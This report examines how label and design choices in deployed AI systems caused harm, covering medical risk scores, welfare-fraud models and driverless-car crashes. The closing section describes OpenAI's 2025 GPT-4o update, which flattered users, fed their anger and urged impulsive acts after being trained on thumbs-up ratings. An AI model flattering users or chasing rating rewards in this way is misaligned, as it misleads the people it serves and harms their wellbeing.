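Watching a decision as it happens relies much less on memory. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital. They observed 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews as 23 managers, most of them radiologists, evaluated AI tools. All five tools in the table had strong published results but disappointed the managers in the hospital's own trials.

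| Tool | Reported score | Source of the developers' labels | Main source of the hospital's labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, with revisions by a neuroradiologist | One neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Estimating bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Went forward |
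| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists | Went forward |
| Detecting breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | One radiologist | Unclear |
| Classifying breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Laboratory results or a diagnosis after one year | One radiologist | Unclear |

The scores are AUCs, except the brain tumour tool's, which measure how closely its outlines match the experts'. The ranges cover different parts of a tumour or different diseases.

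At first, the managers asked who had supplied the labels and how experienced those people were. After the trials, they also asked what information the labels and the tools had left out. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and ignored clinical information that a radiologist would consider. The mammogram tool's developers had radiologists read each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, so that the radiologists and the tool would have the same information. In the hospital, however, ignoring earlier images would count as malpractice. The tool's reported lead over radiologists, 0.11 in AUC, might therefore be smaller when radiologists work normally.

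Lebovitz and colleagues argue that labels capture experts' answers but not the methods that make those answers trustworthy, such as comparing images, consulting colleagues and ordering further tests. Their argument explains some of the tools' disappointing results better than others. Hospitals use different reference atlases to judge bone age, so the tool may have learned a defensible standard that differed from the one local radiologists used. The brain tumour tool's errors were harder to defend. One manager complained that it included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The developers had trained it on cleaner images than the hospital normally gets, which may explain the errors better than any disagreement about labels.

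The developers of the two breast cancer tools had used better evidence than the hospital did. The hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion because biopsy results and long-term records were expensive and often hard to obtain. When a tool and the radiologist disagreed, the trial often could not show which was right. A manager who worked on the mammogram tool said each was wrong in many cases. The tools' poor results may therefore be partly due to the hospital's labels.

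The managers' decisions depended heavily on how serious an error would be and how good the existing method was. The chest tool only changes the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so the managers would tolerate some false alarms. One manager considered the existing way of measuring brain tumours so bad that almost anything would improve on it. The ultrasound tool required radiologists to draw boxes around each lesion, and the managers could not tell whether the benefit was worth the extra time. These trials took place at a single hospital before adoption, so they show how a team caught problems but not how often such tools harm patients.

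While preparing the data to test the chest tool, the managers themselves also changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". This changed how many patients' X-rays would go to the front of the queue, and so which patients would wait.

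## Audits of prediction systems in use

An auditor starts with a system that already affects people, measures what it does to them, and works back to a choice in its design. Researchers who follow a project can watch the team make such choices, but they often leave before anyone feels the consequences. To blame a choice for a harm, the auditor has to show that there was a defensible alternative, that it would have changed the system's behaviour, and that this change would have avoided the harm, and few audits can establish all three.

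### Medical cost in place of medical need

Many American hospitals give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health problems. The help is expensive, so hospitals use software to pick out the patients who seem to need it most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used products.

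The software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year. At the hospital in the audit, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for the program, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile for it. The developer had trained the software to predict the cost of a patient's care in the coming year. Cost was a reasonable thing to predict because the programs exist partly to save money, insurers record costs accurately, and sicker people's care generally costs more. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading ones by how well they predicted cost.

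Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to their medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The bias arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some Black patients found it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, trusted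 doctors less, or got less care from them. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this could not remove the bias because the inputs still included Black patients' lower spending from the previous year.

Checking the model's predictions against cost, the target it was trained to predict, would have revealed no problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed the usual tests of validity as a measure because it is reliable and predictable.

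Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
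| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which still accounted for most of the cost captured among the patients the cost model selected. Because only the target differed, this is unusually strong evidence that the choice of target caused the difference. The developer could have chosen another target, since insurance claims list diagnoses and emergency visits as well as costs.

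The audit's best-known estimate is larger, with Black patients rising from 17.7% to 46.5% of those selected automatically if the bias were removed. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which could not be known in advance, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what changing the prediction target would achieve.

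The evidence of harm is less direct. Doctors made many of the final decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they did so very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues show that healthier people got help while sicker people went without it, but they did not measure how much worse the sicker patients' health became as a result.

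The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The developer and Obermeyer's team then tried a prediction target that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version.

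Choosing cost as the target was a judgement, and a hospital that only wanted to predict its spending could still defend it. Comparing several targets before release would have shown how the choice affected patients, and might not have required much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three targets from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

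### A warning that follows the doctor

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. The company sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high.

To train a model to predict sepsis, someone has to decide which patients had it and when it began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals already record both facts, whereas having doctors review several hundred thousand records would be slow and expensive. Epic also told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis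 has no universally accepted definition. But hospitals bill in different ways, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis or recognise it late, so a model trained on these labels learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, not when it begins.

In 2021 a team at the university tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 stays at its own hospital, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but the team measured 0.63. The model alerted staff to 18% of all patients, yet it missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

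Epic objected that the team had picked a low threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have missed more cases and could not have improved the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This is about 7% of the patients with sepsis, the same figure the auditors considered disappointing.

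Karandeep Singh, one of the auditors, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The audit differed from Epic's analysis in definition, timing and hospital, so it could not show which explained the gap. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of timing alone. They kept the model, hospital and definition the same and varied only which of the model's scores counted.

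| Test of Epic's first model | Scores that count | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own | According to Epic's definition of onset | 0.76–0.83 |
| University of Michigan, 2021 | Before onset, by the auditors' definition | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues | All scores until the patient leaves | 0.87 |
| Kamran and colleagues | Before the patient meets the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Kamran and colleagues | Before any sign that clinicians suspect sepsis | 0.47 |

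The same model can appear good, poor or useless depending on the cutoff time for the predictions being evaluated. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant test before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The doctor would then learn nothing new from an alert. The model also had less data early in a stay, which may account for part of the drop in performance at earlier cutoffs.

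Using clinicians' actions as the label is a judgement call when no perfect definition exists, but using their treatment decisions as an input to an early warning looks more like a mistake, because the warning is supposed to come before the treatment.

A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The model's low score at Michigan may therefore be partly due to the hospital's mix of patients.

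Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, before the first audit appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. But the definition appeared in 2016, two years before Epic released that model in 2018, so the company could have tested the finished model against it.

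*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

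The new version is clearly better, but we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the improvement comes from the new definition of sepsis. Epic also changed the type of model and let each hospital tune it on local data. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 as the ground truth, which favours the version that Epic trained on it. To isolate the effect of the definition, Epic would have to retrain the old model with only the labels changed, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the cost label.

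The 2026 audit has some of the same problems with its labels. To count as a case, a patient needed an order for a lab culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated were counted as not having sepsis. The developer also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count, though a hospital still has to treat them. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of cases, depending on the site.

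Health systems still need to test the new version locally. To catch 60% of cases, one needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Staff would have had to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

Epic could have chosen other defensible labels, and the timing results show that its test overstated how useful the model would be as a warning. But none of these studies measured whether the first model's errors delayed treatment or caused deaths, so it is unknown whether different labels would have saved anyone.

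### Past investigations as labels in Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them each year for breaking the rules. From 2017 to 2021, it chose many of those it investigated using a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build. The model ranked every recipient by risk, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year on average. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and published its audit with WIRED as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

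The labels came from 12,707 earlier investigations, because the city did not know who else had broken the rules. It had not selected everyone it investigated at random. Some investigations followed anonymous tips, and others covered a whole category of people, such as all the men in one postcode. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients.

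A model can learn a false difference between groups if investigators selected people from each group in different ways. Suppose 20% of both men and women break the rules. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It investigates 1,000 women after tips, half of which prove correct, and finds 500. A model trained on these results will predict that women are two and a half times as likely to break the rules, although the true rates are equal. Lighthouse Reports could not establish which groups the real selection had affected.

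The label also combined honest mistakes with deliberate fraud. Rotterdam explained that it wanted to find unreported changes in circumstances before people built up large debts to the city, which is a defensible reason for looking for both. But someone who misunderstands a form and someone who hides an income may have little in common, so one score may predict neither well. People with poor Dutch might make more mistakes on forms, and the model would then treat poor Dutch as a sign of fraud.

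Of the model's 315 inputs, 54 were based on caseworkers' impressions, including comments on a person's appearance and attitude. The software recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment (1) or not (0), so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". Almost any caseworker would have corrected this mistake, but the caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes.

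To test how the inputs affected scores, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data that differed in one characteristic. In one copy everyone was a man, for example, and in the other everyone was a woman. It ran both through the model and counted how many people scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth. Being a woman made someone 1.25 times as likely to score above it, and struggling with Dutch made them 2.2 times as likely. When Lighthouse changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed the threshold as a single Dutch man.

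Being young raised a person's score more than any other characteristic, but the training data contained little evidence to support this. It included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880.

These tests show that the inputs changed the scores, but not that the scores were wrong, because some groups may break the rules more often than others. Lighthouse Reports could not check this because Rotterdam refused to release the labels. It also did not retrain the model on the random sample alone, which would have shown how much the selection of cases had distorted the scores.

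The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, about 32 in every 100 would find one using the model, compared with 21 using random selection. About two thirds of the people the model selected would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed another measure of the model's accuracy, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right.

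Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times, and it agreed that using language skills was unacceptable because they can stand in for ethnic background. The city had already suspended the model in 2021 after outside auditors criticised it, although some later accounts suggest that the journalists' investigation caused the suspension. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have found the bias before launch by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy.

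That argument supports the first part of the case for blame, since the city could have left out the impressions and the language inputs. The controlled tests support the second part, because changing these inputs changed who was flagged. The harm is harder to trace to the model. Investigators could search people's homes and count their toothbrushes, and people could lose their benefits over small errors, but a random check could have led to the same treatment.

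### A careful attempt in Amsterdam

Amsterdam knew about these problems when it developed its own model, Smart Check, from 2019. Caseworkers already screened new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people, be right more often, and treat groups fairly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project.

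The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and gave it only 15 inputs, leaving out age, gender and nationality. It consulted the firm Deloitte, its own data protection officer and the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The city dropped some inputs at the council's request, but the council still opposed the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

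The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city acknowledged that deciding which applications were "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. The city also had to choose a definition of "fair". In Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the first version of the model looks unfair to different people depending on the definition.

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
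|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who did not need investigating, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flags, what share did not need investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data were labelled "investigation worthy". When those rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot produce equal figures for both groups in every row.

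Amsterdam chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This is defensible, but it can leave blameless people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in another. Suppose 90% of one group and 60% of another are blameless, and the model wrongly flags 9% of all the people in each group. A blameless person then has a 10% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 15% chance in the second.

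The city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. That version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

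To correct the model, the data scientists gave some training examples more weight. For example, if 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label "investigation worthy", counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as about 0.83 makes both totals 50. The other Western applicants then count as about 0.83 each and the other non-Western applicants as 1.25, which keeps each group's total at 100. In the weighted data, there is no overall link between nationality and the label. The method assumes that the original difference was an error or that the model should ignore it, and nobody can tell which from the labels alone.

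After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city then used it on real applications between June and August 2023.

The results were much worse. The model flagged more people than the old process, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a bias the city had not looked for. The correction for nationality had made this bias worse for full-time parents.

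The system probably produced the extra flags because more than half its training examples had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. A threshold that suits the training examples is too low for real applicants, as with Perspective's half-toxic reference set. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications, so chance may have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged about a tenth of 800 women and 800 men, a gap of 22% would be 88 women against 72 men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged three tenths, a gap of 22% or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The correction might also have been too strong for the newer applicants, who could have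 differed from those in the earlier test.

In November 2023 the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, cancelled the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The pilot's manager had wanted another year to improve it. Cancelling meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had already found to be biased, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a choice.

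Because the city worked carefully, it noticed the failure within months, though it did not prevent it. Checking the corrected model on one set of applications could not guarantee that it would be fair on the next. The city also could not check every group, since correcting for nationality could make things worse for parents. No single choice in Amsterdam meets the test for blame, because although the city had alternatives at every stage, nobody has shown that a different fairness definition, set of weights or source of labels would have worked in the pilot.

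The Participation Council objected to building the model at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested looking instead for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A fairness test cannot show which aim to choose, but a person wrongly flagged by de Zwart's system would receive an unnecessary offer of help instead of being investigated.

### Which systems get audited

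Auditors rarely get this much access. Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over its model. Even Rotterdam refused to release its training data, but it accidentally included the data in the code of a web page of charts, as Feathers (2023) recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

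Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the auditors' tests itself and sent them the totals. Other audits could work the same way, but auditors would have to trust the results they are sent. When Amsterdam repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not reproduce all the original figures, although the overall results were similar.

The audited systems are not a random sample. Journalists tend to look for systems that seem harmful, and a finding of bias makes a better story than a clean result, which would make faults look too common. But Amsterdam was open partly because it had worked hard on fairness, and organisations with worse systems may refuse access. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so these audits cannot show what share of prediction systems have such faults. In medicine, there is also no central reporting when faulty AI leads to poor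 care, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*.

The audit of the system that predicted medical costs probably applies more widely than the others, because most of the industry predicted costs too. The Rotterdam findings depend much more on how one city chose whom to investigate.

Audits are also better at finding a badly chosen prediction target than an instruction that every annotator misread. The target is a single decision that usually appears in the design documents, and an auditor with the data can replace it and retrain the model. To find the misread instruction, an auditor would have to know what it meant and relabel the examples.

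## Accident investigations and company post-mortems

Accident investigators start from one event and work out what led to it. They often get records that an auditor would struggle to obtain, such as a second-by-second log of what a car's software detected. But an accident has many causes, and nobody can run it again with one of them changed. Instead, investigators use simulations or compare the system before and after a fix. When a company investigates its own failure, outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish.

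As with an audit, a judgement call is to blame for harm only if another defensible choice would have prevented it by changing what the system did.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

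| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
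| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, though she was now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

All this time she was walking across the road from left to right. The sensors worked and first detected her when the car was about 350 feet away.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions and started again.

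Suppose a person is 6 metres from the car's lane and, one second later, 4.6 metres from it. Software that connects the two sightings can calculate a speed of 1.4 metres per second and predict that the person will reach the lane in a little over three seconds. If it treats the second sighting as a new object, it has only one position and can't calculate a speed. Because of this reset, the software could not work out that something was crossing the road unless it first settled on what the thing was. A possible defence of the reset is that a change of class can mean the sensors have picked up something else.

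The software also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, and this woman was not. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The omission looks like a mistake, because Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered them.

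The braking rules involved a judgement call. When avoiding a collision would take unusually hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber feared that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The NTSB accepted that such a pause may be reasonable in a system under development. It was more critical of the rule for when hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that case the software only slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert, although braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

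The pause probably mattered less than it seems to. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full force the software allowed, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash Uber raised that limit fourfold, which, with immediate braking, would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

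Better prediction would have made more difference. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's past positions and allowed for jaywalkers. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Braking that early would have avoided the emergency stage, so the improvement must have come from better detection, classification or prediction, not from removing the pause. However, Uber's own staff ran the simulation, and the new version contained many changes, so the result does not show how much the reset alone contributed.

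The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency so that both systems could run, which shows there was a defensible alternative to switching Volvo's off, though it took extra engineering.

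Even so, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the software. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

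The software was therefore not solely to blame. Uber knew it was unfinished and relied on a person to catch its failures. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, after a tablet made the second operator's note-taking easier. This was a judgement call, and a second operator might well have objected to the phone. Supervisors also rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators, which is harder to defend. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at spotting failures as these become rarer. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

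The NTSB does not assign fault, and the law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Its "probable cause" therefore does not establish that the operator, rather than the designers, was to blame. The death might have been avoided if the prediction rules had been different, if Volvo's automatic braking had been left on, or if the operator had not been using a phone.

### The hidden half of a bus

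In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. No one was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the car detected both sections of the articulated bus as it pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then blocked the car's view of the front. When the bus slowed, the software still calculated that the hidden front section was moving forward and would take the rear with it, so the car braked too late. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* adds that the software had identified the bus as articulated and predicted that the rear would follow the front's predicted path.

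Treating the bus as two connected sections was sensible, because the rear of a turning bus does follow the front. The mistake was to give a guess about the section the car couldn't see more weight than the slowing of the section right in front of it. Cruise replaced the software on all its cars within two days, and its tests indicated that the problem would not recur. The case that software was a cause is therefore much simpler than in Tempe, although all the evidence comes from Cruise.

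Cruise called the problem exceptionally rare and pointed out that its cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. But it had introduced the faulty feature on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, so any miles driven before then don't show how often the fault would cause a collision. Better evidence comes from Cruise's simulations, in which similar crashes were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions.

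*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, in IEEE Spectrum, explains this crash differently. Cummings writes that Cruise blamed a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. She adds that the model rejected correct readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If the software didn't account for long buses, Cruise needed more examples of them, but more examples might not have helped if the software already accounted for the bus's ability to bend and relied too much on that. The recall report, which does not mention the bus's dimensions, is the better source because Cruise filed it with the regulator eleven days after the crash and it describes the sequence of events in detail.

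### A wrong answer about a school bus

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, have repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn the arm. It had already updated the software. Waymo said the fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

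On January 12, 2026, about a month after the recall, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It did not hit anyone. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

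The worker's answer was a plain mistake. Letting one answer settle the matter was a design choice, and its merits depend on how often workers are wrong and how bad each error is. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

9 × 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of about 16%. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when the probability is below about 1%. A second "No" from another worker would bring it down to 0.4%, provided that the two workers' errors were independent. Two people looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake.

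Waymo could instead have required the car to wait until its own sensors showed that the arm was back in, but a car that mistook a parked bus for an active one could then block the road. Waymo's recall report mentions features designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, so the company had reasons to avoid unnecessary waiting. Either this rule or a second worker's check would probably have kept the car where it was, though the second worker might also have said "No". The car passed the bus without hitting anyone, so keeping it there would have prevented the danger and the breach of the law, but no injury.

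The incident also shows why the recall might not have been enough. The car stopped, so better detection of school buses might not have helped if a worker could then tell it to drive on. Waymo would also have had to change what the workers saw, how it trained them, or how much authority their answers had.

Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added a March 25 case to its investigation. On November 9, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.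 In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo replied that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The problem may have become rarer, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

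### An update that users liked

Companies writing post-mortems of chatbots rarely have anything like a car's log to work from. OpenAI's account of one ChatGPT update is unusually frank about the decisions behind the update. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

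OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes made at once to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

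Each change had looked good by itself, but small shifts that are acceptable alone may not be acceptable in combination. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and each of three changes multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. Any one of them raises the share to 27%, but all three together raise it to 46%. A team that tested the changes one at a time could approve all three and be surprised by the result.

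OpenAI also tested the combined model, with mostly good results. Its standard test questions showed no serious problem, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But this trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and a test based on their ratings counts that as an improvement.

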